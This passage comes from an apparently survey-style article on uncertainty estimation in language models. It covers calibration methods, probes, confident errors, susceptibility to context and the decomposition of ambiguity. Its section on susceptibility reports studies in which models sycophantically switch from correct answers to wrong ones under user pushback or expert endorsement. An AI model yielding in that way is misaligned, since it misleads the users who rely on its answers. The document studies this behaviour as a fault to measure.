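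Questions on which the two models choose different options cause the problem. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives 60% to A and 40% to B, while the assistant gives 95% to B. The base model's 60% is its confidence in A, which is little help in estimating how often the assistant is right when it picks B. Since post-training usually improves accuracy, the base model's 40% for B is likely to be too low. Fitting $\tau$ still lowers the assistant's 95% towards that 40%, but it can't fall below 50%, because dividing the scores by a positive number never changes which option scores higher. The assistant's confidence gets closer to 50% as $\tau$ grows, so the question pushes $\tau$ towards infinity. When Luo and colleagues fitted $\tau$ on such questions alone, it kept increasing.

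Their method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), fits $\tau$ only on the questions where both models choose the same option. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it cut the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Fitting $\tau$ on the small labelled sets for each subject gave 9.7%. The reference can also be the base version of a different model. OpenAI hasn't released the base model behind GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used that of Gemma 3 12B and cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, applying DACA to P(True) reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B from 31.0% to 5.2%.

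A single $\tau$ barely changes the ranking of answers, and for a yes-or-no score such as P(True) it doesn't change the ranking at all. DACA can therefore correct an assistant that is consistently overconfident, but can't help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones. DACA also fits $\tau$ only on questions where the models agree, which are probably easier than the rest, and then applies it to every question. *SupportCal* (2026) keeps the single $\tau$ but uses pretrained reference models to weight each question in the fit.

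*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to score each answer separately, which also works for free text. The assistant writes an answer, the base model reads the question and answer, and the average probability it gives the answer's tokens becomes the confidence. This requires running a second model. Another version needs less compute. It trains a linear map from the assistant's final hidden states to the base model's, then feeds the result through the base model's output layer. Neither version needs labels. The first needs only the assistant's text and access to its base model, while the second also needs the assistant's hidden states. Companies rarely release the base models behind their commercial assistants, so both versions are hard to use with those assistants.

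Tan and colleagues tested BaseCal on five datasets with assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Re-scoring cut ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best label-free alternative, and the version that needs less compute cut it by 35.3%. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.17 to 0.03, but a low ECE on trivia does not guarantee a low ECE on other factual questions. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, another question-answering set, ECE remained between 0.21 and 0.32 for all three assistants, while temperature scaling with labels reached 0.05 to 0.13.

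### When the base model is a good reference

Both methods assume that the base model is well calibrated on the task. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why it might be. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to its top answer on certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its training loss by moving some probability to other answers. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question, before it generates any text, how likely it is to give each answer.

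That condition usually holds for "What is the capital of France?" and often fails for a math problem the model has to work through. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it from models that reason step by step or from models trained with rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on trivia and math, using the share of the most common answer among 50 samples as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When the base models reasoned step by step on math, they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but was only slightly more common than the alternatives.

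Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition without labels by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's own answers would be distributed. On school math problems, the Qwen2.5 models that learned this easily were also better calibrated.

Their result supports the assumption behind DACA and BaseCal but doesn't establish it. They measured how often a base model gives its most common answer, whereas BaseCal uses the probability that the base model assigns to the words of an answer the assistant wrote. That probability may be low for a correct answer if the assistant phrases it in a way the base model rarely would.

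Two results for Qwen3 models go against the assumption. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that confidence taken from the base model did worse than self-consistency for all five Qwen3 reasoning models tested, on trivia and science questions as well as math. Tao and colleagues found that the post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions. Their prompts asked for brief reasoning before the answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues would expect a base model's calibration to fail in that setting. So when an assistant reasons at length, its base model's confidence may be a worse guide to its chance of error than the consistency of its own repeated answers.

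### Training a probe on easy questions

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether the model's answer is right. Running one takes almost no extra compute, but training it requires examples of right and wrong answers. As models improve, they make too few mistakes on questions with known answers to provide the wrong examples, and a probe trained on hardly any errors learns to predict that every answer is right.

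In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) avoid this problem by temporarily impairing the model. They use either dropout, which switches off random parts of the attention layers, or unlearning, which briefly trains the model to do worse on easy questions so that it becomes less sure of its answers. They train the probe on the impaired model's hidden states and answers, then use it on the original model, whose accuracy doesn't change. They impair the model by the amount that makes the probe's predictions on easy questions vary most, so they don't need hard questions to choose the setting.

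The method still needs correctness labels for easy questions (1,000 in this study) and removes only the need for labels on hard ones. The researchers tested it on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, dropout cut the ECE of a probe that reads the finished answer from 0.46 to 0.10, but also lowered its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.71. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and probe but lowered the AUROC in 6, so most of the benefit comes from more realistic confidence. However, for Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, the ECE was still above 0.5 with dropout. On easy questions, dropout often made calibration worse.

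One can also train a probe without any correctness labels by teaching it to predict another estimator's score. Cao and colleagues trained one on the output of their multiple-choice method. On the dataset it was trained for, it did about as well as a probe trained on correctness labels, and on other data it did much better. Such a probe takes less compute to run than the estimator, but it also learns to reproduce the estimator's mistakes.

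### Errors that a model repeats

All the single-model estimators have trouble detecting confident errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a wrong answer as a confident error if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They tested how well each estimator separated right answers from confident errors and, separately, from all other errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and a set of science questions.

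| Estimator | Confident errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained with labels | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three label-free estimators on ordinary errors and the worst on confident ones. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a confident error has an entropy of about 0. It therefore scores at best the same as a right answer that the model also repeats every time, and it looks safer than a right answer that varies. The other two estimators use information beyond agreement between samples and can still identify some confident errors.

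In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, confident errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Different models tend to make different confident errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same confident error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one. Adding a second probe on another model's hidden states raised the AUROC on confident errors to between 0.81 and 0.93, though both probes needed labels for training.

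Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that this weakness is built into the mainstream methods because they are a form of unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups and measures how concentrated they are, and related methods do much the same with a similarity graph. Clustering can show that answers are similar but not that they are correct. A low score therefore shows only that the model's answers are stable, whether the film title it gives is wrong, like "The Gangster", or correct.

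They extend the argument to P(True), which they say sorts the model's hidden states into confident and doubtful regions. Their evidence is a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) fall in different areas. This is weak support because the model computes P(True) from those hidden states, so states that produce very different values must differ. Tan and colleagues' results are also evidence against treating P(True) like semantic entropy, since P(True) did better than chance on confident errors for every model and dataset.

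Chen and colleagues also checked whether three estimators flag the same questions. They ran Qwen2.5 32B on QASC, a set of school science questions, and listed the questions each estimator rated most uncertain. They then compared two lists at a time using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either one, so identical lists score 1. The graph-based method estimates how many distinct meanings a set of answers contains.

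| Pair of estimators | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and graph-based | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Graph-based and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |

Two lists drawn at random would score about 0.05, 0.11 and 0.18. The top 10% lists from semantic entropy and P(True) share only about 15% of their questions, compared with 10% by chance. Someone deciding which answers to check would therefore check mostly different ones depending on which list they used. The result covers one model and one dataset, and it doesn't show that either list is useless. Two noisy scores can each be informative and still place different questions at the extremes, in which case using both would catch more errors than using one.

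The argument does not cover several of the methods above. Chen and colleagues exempt token probabilities, though they note that these do poorly on free text. They also exempt probes trained on labels, which they favour, and comparisons between independently trained models, which they dismiss as too expensive for most users. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid most of that expense by using models that other companies have already trained.

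Nearly all the AUROCs above show that these scores rank answers better than chance, but Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate such averages. A method with an AUROC of 0.80 can still give high confidence to the one false answer that a doctor or lawyer relies on. Chen and colleagues want researchers to measure how many confident errors a score catches while raising almost no false alarms, and to test it first on problems with checkable answers, such as code and math. Both tests need labels, so they can help someone choose an estimator but can't show how well it works on data that nobody can label.

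An estimator can have a good overall AUROC and still miss confident errors. If every error is compared with the same right answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for confident and other errors, weighted by how common each kind is. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.52 on confident errors and 0.92 on the rest. The overall AUROC would be about 0.82 if a quarter of the errors were confident, and about 0.62 if three quarters were. A good average therefore shows that most errors in that test were detectable, and the same estimator could do much worse with a stronger model whose remaining errors are mostly confident. Semantic entropy can't reveal this shift, because a confident error gets the same score as a right answer that the model always repeats.

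## Susceptibility: how easily an answer can be moved

Susceptibility measures how easily added text changes a model's answer. Repeating the Matthau question doesn't expose Gemma's error, but adding a sentence that mentions "The Kentuckian" might. If the model switches at once, its original answer was weakly held, even though it gave that answer consistently. If it doesn't switch, it has firmly learned either the correct answer or a mistake.

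### Mutual information between context and answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define a question's susceptibility as the mutual information between the answer and the context placed before the question. *Mutual information* is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Here it is how much better someone could predict the model's answer if they knew which context the model had read. With $C$ for the context, $A$ for the answer and $q$ for the question,

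$$\chi(q) = I(C; A \mid q) = H(A \mid q) - H(A \mid C, q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the answers pooled over all contexts. The second is the entropy within each context, averaged over contexts.

Suppose there are two equally likely contexts and two possible answers. The favoured answer has a probability of 0.9 under one context and 0.5 under the other, so its pooled probability is 0.7. Measured in bits (with logarithms to base 2), the entropy of a 70–30 split is 0.88, that of a 90–10 split is 0.47, and that of a 50–50 split is 1. The susceptibility is

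$$\chi = 0.88 - \frac{0.47 + 1}{2} \approx 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

If the favoured answer had a probability of 0.5 under both contexts, both terms would be 1 and the susceptibility would be 0, even though the model is as unsure as it can be between two answers. A model that always gives one answer after the first context and the other answer after the second has a susceptibility of 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely contexts.

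Counting how often the top answer changes is simpler, but it can miss large changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. In *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) give the example of a context that lowers an answer's probability from 95% to 51%, which this count would not detect.

The formula compares each context with the average over contexts, not with the question on its own. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 with the question alone and 0.5 after every context. Every context lowers the probability by 0.4, but the susceptibility is 0 because they all lower it to the same value. Counting the bare question as a context, with half the total weight, raises the susceptibility to 0.15 bits. Measuring whether added text moves a model from its original answer therefore requires including the bare question.

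### Sampling contexts, and a shortcut

Testers average over a sample of texts because they can't cover every possible one. Du and colleagues took 122 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country, and filled in templates to make 600 contexts for each. A third were plain statements ("The capital of X is Y"), a third were emphatic versions beginning with "Definitely", and a third were denials. To save compute, they used the model's probabilities for the next token instead of sampling whole answers. This can merge different answers that start with the same word, such as "The Gangster" and "The Kentuckian".

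They tested the method on models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Scores changed little when they drew a different sample of contexts. For open-ended questions, contexts that mentioned the person or place in the question moved answers significantly more than other contexts did, for at least 95% of the kinds of fact. But only 6 of the 600 contexts mentioned any given person or place, so a question can have a low score even if relevant contexts move its answer a lot.

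This method also requires running the model 600 times per question. Liu and colleagues propose a shortcut called *Fisher susceptibility*. A model converts its input into a long list of numbers, $\theta$, before processing it. The shortcut measures how sharply the answer probabilities would change if someone nudged the question's numbers slightly:

$$\chi^*(q) = \sum_a p(a \mid q)\, \big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log p(a \mid q) \big\rVert^2$$

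The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how fast an answer's log-probability changes as the numbers in $\theta$ change. In practice the sum covers only the most probable next tokens. The calculation was about 70 times faster than sampling 256 contexts. However, it requires the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial assistants.

The derivation assumes that a context acts like a small nudge, equally likely in every direction. Liu and colleagues say this assumption has no theoretical basis and rely on experiments to support it. Across 14 models, the shortcut's correlation with the sampled score was 0.27 to 0.66 on open questions and 0.20 to 0.40 on yes-or-no questions. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, though Liu and colleagues call the agreement strong. The two methods also give different results for familiar subjects. Du and colleagues found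 lower susceptibility for well-known people and places, whereas Liu and colleagues found no difference and say their approximation may be the reason.

### What a high score means

Two models can have the same susceptibility score for different reasons. Suppose one model raises an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 after reading an encyclopedia entry, and another does so after a user says "I think it's that one". Both score 0.15 bits if the bare question counts as a context, but only the first model has a good reason to raise the probability.

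Relevant evidence should move an answer. A model that still says "The Gangster" after reading Matthau's filmography is ignoring its source.

A user's pushback, such as "Are you sure?", carries little information about the film, so it should have little effect on the answer. How much effect is reasonable depends on who is objecting. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* that an assistant for physicians should leave room for expert correction, while one for patients should be harder to move.

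A model shouldn't adopt a wrong answer because it was suggested, but without labels a tester may not know which suggestions are wrong. The tester can instead suggest two incompatible answers in separate conversations. At most one can be right, so a model that accepts both is too easy to move.

Rewording alone adds no information, so it shouldn't change the answer. But Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that paraphrases can change a model's probabilities. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats a conclusion that changes with superficial rewording as a sign of fragile reasoning. This assumes that the new wording means the same as the old.

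A high score is therefore a fault when it comes from rewordings, misleading suggestions or most pushback, but not when it comes from good evidence. A score averaged over a mixture of these contexts has no clear meaning, so a tester needs a separate score for each kind of context. Fisher susceptibility has the same problem as the averaged score because it doesn't refer to any particular contexts.

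Tests need care to separate the effect of suggesting another answer from the effect of bare pushback. SycEval, a benchmark for *sycophancy* (the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy), reported that models give in more often when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, September 2026) audited the benchmark and found that the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones said only that the model was wrong. The benchmark was therefore partly comparing suggestions with bare pushback, not just early objections with late ones.

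Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Some of this increase may come from the measure itself, because an objection that names no answer gives the model nothing to match. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

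Moving the instruction about how to format the reply from the objection to the question made one model give way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions, and all the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Still, the audit shows that a susceptibility score can depend on template details that its designer didn't mean to test.

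### Uncertain models yield more

Guo and colleagues tested whether models yield more when they are unsure. They asked seven models ten-option multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 answers to each (50 for GPT-5.4) and computed the entropy of those answers. They then gave each model a four-option version of each question, let it choose, suggested another wrong option and asked for a final decision. The table gives the percentage of questions on which models switched. "Certain" means every sampled answer was the same.

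| Questions | Seven-model average, certain | Seven-model average, uncertain | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |

On all four question sets, models switched answers more often when they were uncertain, but the difference varied widely. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of questions when certain and 77.2% when uncertain. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B switched on about 5% whether certain or uncertain. Most of the models switched more readily when the suggested option was one they had often chosen themselves. Models also generally switched more readily when the suggestion came from an expert.

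Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates two quantities that a switch rate combines. One is the model's *truth margin*, the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false answer. The other is the push, the amount by which pressure lowers that margin. The model switches when the push exceeds the margin.

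Suppose a user's remark lowers the margin by 1.5. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.99 starts with a margin of 4.6, and its probability falls to 0.96. A model that gave it 0.7 starts with a margin of 0.85, and its probability falls to 0.34, so it switches answers. Susceptibility therefore overlaps with estimated error, because the same drop in margin changes the probability more when the model starts out unsure. It adds information only where an answer moves more or less than its starting probability would predict.

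De Marez and colleagues measured both quantities in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had one true and one false option, and the model had to prefer the true one at first. When a prompt said that an expert favoured the false option, models switched 55% of the time. When the user gave their own opinion instead, models switched 17% of the time if the user sounded very unsure and 47% of the time if the user sounded very sure. Prompts that mentioned the user's status or a reward without naming an answer had almost no effect.

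Post-training made models more resistant to pressure, mainly by raising the truth margin. On the same questions, base models switched answers 23.3% of the time and post-trained models 16.3%. Pressure shifted the margins of both groups by about the same amount, relative to the spread of each model's own margins. This comparison covers only 87 questions. The benefit also depended on model size. Post-trained models resisted better in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Larger post-trained models switched less often than smaller ones, while base models showed no clear trend with size.

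By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that neither size nor further training lowered Fisher susceptibility. Both results can be true because Liu and colleagues tested small nudges in every direction, while the other study tested endorsements of a false answer.

De Marez and colleagues also raise a possible conflict with calibration work. Training that makes a model less overconfident could shrink the truth margin and make it easier to talk the model out of right answers. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it matters for anyone who trains a model to hedge.

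Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that current models give in mostly when they can't check the user's claim. They tested eight models with extended reasoning turned off. In each conversation, a user insisted three times on a particular answer, which was wrong if the question had a known answer. Models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when a single clue ruled out the user's answer and 48.0% when ruling it out took 12 or 16 clues.

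On the hard puzzles, models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they usually failed to solve the puzzle, and in 3.5% when they usually solved it. When Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned at maximum effort, neither adopted a wrong answer on any reasoning problem. A high score may therefore mean only that the model had no chance to work out the problem, so testers should use the same reasoning settings that users will have.

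However, susceptibility isn't always a sign of missing knowledge. When the user pressed for a personal choice, which has no correct answer, models endorsed it 77.0% of the time.

### Yielding while certain

Models also yield for reasons other than uncertainty. In Guo and colleagues' test, models switched on 10% to 29% of questions on average even when they had always given the same answer, and Qwen 2.5 32B switched on 48.9% of the diagnosis questions. De Marez and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 changed answers in which it had stated 98.9% confidence, although stated confidence is a poor guide to internal confidence.

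The evidence doesn't establish Guo and colleagues' claim that such switches are "pure sycophancy" caused by post-training. They tested no base models, and a model can give the same answer a hundred times without having good grounds for it. It might repeat "The Gangster" every time because it fails to recall any alternative, then switch when someone mentions a better candidate.

If so, susceptibility could expose some confident errors that repeated sampling misses. Guo and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because they didn't compare switch rates for right and wrong first answers. Yang and colleagues' puzzle results offer some support, but they grouped the puzzles by whether the model could solve them, not by how consistently it answered. A direct test would require labelled questions that the model answers the same way every time.

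### Showing a model its own answers

A model may be unsure because it lacks a fact or because the outcome is a matter of chance. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) separates the two by adding context to the prompt of a small model trained on made-up questions with one-bit answers. Some questions had a fixed answer that the model could in principle know, and others had random answers. When the prompt included a copy of the question with an answer, the model moved towards that answer if the question was knowable, whether or not the answer was right. If the question was random, the model's probabilities stayed the same.

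In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues turned a similar idea into a method called *iterative prompting*. Sharma and David (2025) describe the steps in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*. A program samples several answers from the model, adds each one to the original question, and asks again. It then groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the mutual information between the earlier answer and the new one, which is susceptibility with the model's own answers as the contexts.

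Suppose a model asked to name a US president born in Virginia is equally likely to say Washington or Jefferson. If the split is still 50–50 after it sees either name, the mutual information is 0. Now suppose it splits evenly between John Astin and Ted Cassidy on the Gomez question, but repeats whichever name it sees 90% of the time. The mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Semantic entropy is the same for both questions, but the higher mutual information on the second suggests a missing fact. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, identifies questions with several good answers as the case where the method is useful.

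Iterative prompting has two weaknesses. Including "Washington" in the prompt might act as a cue to name someone else, which would raise the score even though the model can name both presidents correctly. If a model always answers "The Gangster", every context is the same and the mutual information is 0, so the method can't detect confident errors.

The mutual information score also did poorly when Sharma and David adapted it to programming problems. They correlated each score with the share of tests that a program passed, where a more negative correlation is better. For GPT-3.5 on easy problems, the correlation was −0.22 for mutual information and −0.56 for an entropy score. They suggest that the problems were unambiguous, which left little harmless variation for the method to filter out. Their calculations call for some caution because the joint probabilities in their worked example add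 up to 1.09 instead of 1.

### Dividing confidence among rival claims

Suggestibility can also inflate a model's reported confidence. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might, when asked about each claim separately, give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) use this example in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* to argue that when a model knows little about a subject, merely showing it a claim makes the claim seem more likely.

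Their method, DINCO, asks the model to produce rival claims and rate each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original claim by the total:

$$\text{adjusted confidence} = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_i w_i f(c_i)\right)}$$

Here $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the original claim and $f(c_i)$ the confidence in each rival. The weights $w_i$, which come from a smaller language model, reduce the influence of rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the original.

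Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "The Gangster", 0.6 to "The Kentuckian" and 0.3 to a third film, all with a weight of 1. The total is 1.8, so the adjusted confidence is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. If the ratings were 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the total would be 0.4, and dividing by it would raise the confidence to 0.75. The floor of 1 on the total prevents this and leaves the confidence at 0.3.

DINCO then averages the adjusted confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the claim. If the model always answers "The Gangster", that share is 1 and the final score is 0.75, which is lower than the original 0.9 but still high for a wrong answer. Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, and the adjustment lowers the confidence only if the model rates some of the rivals as plausible.

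To test the idea, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions. As they expected, the total confidence over rival answers was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong, although the model also gave many wrong answers a confidence near 0. Across several models, DINCO's ECE was lower than the next best method's by an average of 0.099 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA. DINCO with 10 calls to the model did better than counting agreement among 100 samples.

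DINCO assumes that suggestibility inflates the ratings of all rival claims by the same factor. But mentioning a famous film could easily raise its rating more than mentioning an obscure one would. DINCO also assumes that only one of the rivals can be true, which is doubtful when the question has two readings, as "first movie" does. High confidence in two different films could then be justified, but DINCO would treat it as a sign of ignorance.

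## Ambiguity: when a question has several readings

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two right answers, because Sterling Holloway voiced it in Disney's 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Is a Clarification?* A model that knows both answers may still give different names on different runs, because the question doesn't specify the film. *Ambiguity* is the part of the spread in answers that comes from reading the question in different ways. Readings count only if they change the answer, so if Holloway had voiced the snake in both films, the ambiguity would be zero.

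### Other reasons for answers to vary

Missing knowledge can produce the same spread of answers. For example, Gemma switches between John Astin and Ted Cassidy even though the question about Gomez has one reading and one right answer.

Some questions need no clarification but have several correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that answers "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half is right every time.

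Other answers change over time. "Who holds the men's marathon world record?" normally refers to today's record, but a model's training text may name different runners from different years. The model needs a current source to answer correctly. The question is ambiguous only if the user might mean another date.

Finally, the outcome may depend on real chance. Neither more knowledge nor a clearer question would let a model predict whether a fair coin will land heads, so the best answer gives the odds.

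Ten replies that split five to five could come from any of these causes. Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more knowledge would remove it and *aleatoric* if it wouldn't. Many papers classify ambiguity, multiple correct answers and chance as aleatoric, although only ambiguity goes away when the user explains what they meant.

### Splitting the entropy of the answers

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate ambiguity from the rest by spelling out the readings. A model writes several clarified versions of the question, and a model then answers each version repeatedly. With $A$ for the answer, $R$ for the reading and $q$ for the question,

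$$\underbrace{H(A \mid q)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{I(A; R \mid q)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{H(A \mid R, q)}_{\text{remaining entropy}}$$

This is the susceptibility formula rearranged, with readings in place of contexts. The total is again the entropy of the pooled answers, and the remaining entropy is the average entropy within each reading.

Suppose the two *Jungle Book* films are equally likely readings, and the model always answers "Holloway" for one and "Johansson" for the other. The pooled answers split evenly, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropy within each reading is 0, so the ambiguity is 1 bit. Suppose instead that the Gomez question has only one reading and the model splits evenly between Astin and Cassidy. The total entropy is again 1 bit, but fixing the reading doesn't reduce it, so the ambiguity is 0 and the remaining entropy is 1 bit.

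A question can be ambiguous and also leave the model unsure of the answer. If the model is sure of Holloway under one reading but splits evenly between Johansson and another actor for the 2016 film, the pooled shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The entropy remaining once the reading is fixed is the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5 bits, which leaves 1 bit of ambiguity.

A model may always answer "Holloway" to the original question, which makes its semantic entropy 0. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a concentrated distribution of answers to a question with several readings "ambiguity collapse". Pooling over the clarified questions can still reveal the ambiguity, because if the model names a different actor for each of the two films, the decomposition finds 1 bit.

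The remaining entropy measures missing knowledge only if nothing else makes the answers vary. On the Civil War question, a model that names each side half the time has 1 bit of remaining entropy even though no knowledge is missing. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that treating the remainder as missing knowledge requires ambiguity to be the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they rely mainly on the ambiguity term.

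### Generating the readings

Hou and colleagues had GPT-4 write the clarifications, showing it 16 similar questions as examples each time. They also trained a small Llama model to write them. GPT-3.5 then answered each version ten times. Their main test used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of search queries that human annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear and whose readings they had listed.

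The ambiguity term separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.67 using the small model's readings, 0.72 using GPT-4's, and 0.90 using the annotators'. Semantic entropy and asking the model whether the question was ambiguous both scored 0.55. The 0.90 is an upper bound, because the same annotations determine which questions count as ambiguous, but the gap between 0.72 and 0.90 suggests that finding the readings is the hard part. AmbigQA notes that many ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

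If the generator misses the 2016 film, every clarified question leads to "Holloway" and the measured ambiguity falls from 1 bit to 0. A clarification that is too vague, such as "the snake in Disney's *The Jungle Book*", still fits both films, so the spread between Holloway and Johansson stays in the remaining entropy and looks like missing knowledge.

The ambiguity also depends on the weights, which reflect how often the generator writes each reading. This may differ from how often users mean it. If nine in ten clarifications specify the 1967 film, the ambiguity is 0.47 bits instead of the 1 bit an even split would give.

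Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, also object that a model that rewrites an ambiguous question may settle on one reading before anyone has measured the ambiguity. They use mechanical edits instead, such as swapping in synonyms, expanding "Who's" to "Who is", or putting "Hey so" in front of the question. They then pool the answers to all the versions and measure how much those answers disagree.

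These edits avoid choosing a reading, but they lost much of the signal on AmbigQA questions, where the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.63 depending on the model and type of edit. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.79 on a set of questions about photographs, where it was unclear which object the question referred to. The pooled score also doesn't separate ambiguity from missing knowledge, since small edits can switch a model between two guesses as easily as between two readings.

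### Questions with known answer distributions

Most tests of uncertainty scores use questions with one right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on questions with several right answers. They took questions from AmbigQA and MAQA and rephrased each to ask for only one answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

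They estimated how probability should be divided among the answers by counting the passages in English Wikipedia that support each one. A program searched for passages containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer, and a language model checked that each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or about 35%, 36% and 28%. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

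They defined a model's missing knowledge as the distance between this reference distribution $p^*$ and the model's own distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p^*(a) \log \frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)}$$

The distance is 0 when the two match. The table shows how well four methods ranked questions by this distance, on a scale that works like AUROC. The ranges cover the base and post-trained versions of three models, except in the last row, which combines the three models.

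| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probes on hidden states | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting, which shows a model its own earlier answers, was designed for such questions but did no better than semantic entropy. The gap between semantic entropy's scores on TriviaQA and MAQA widened with model size. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model to the 27-billion-parameter one, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA.

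Tomov and colleagues explain the failure with a short proof. Suppose a model asked to name a princess in *Frozen* gives Elsa and Anna 50% each. Its distance from the reference distribution is 0 if that distribution is also even, but 1 bit if Elsa is the only right answer. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it alone must be the same too.

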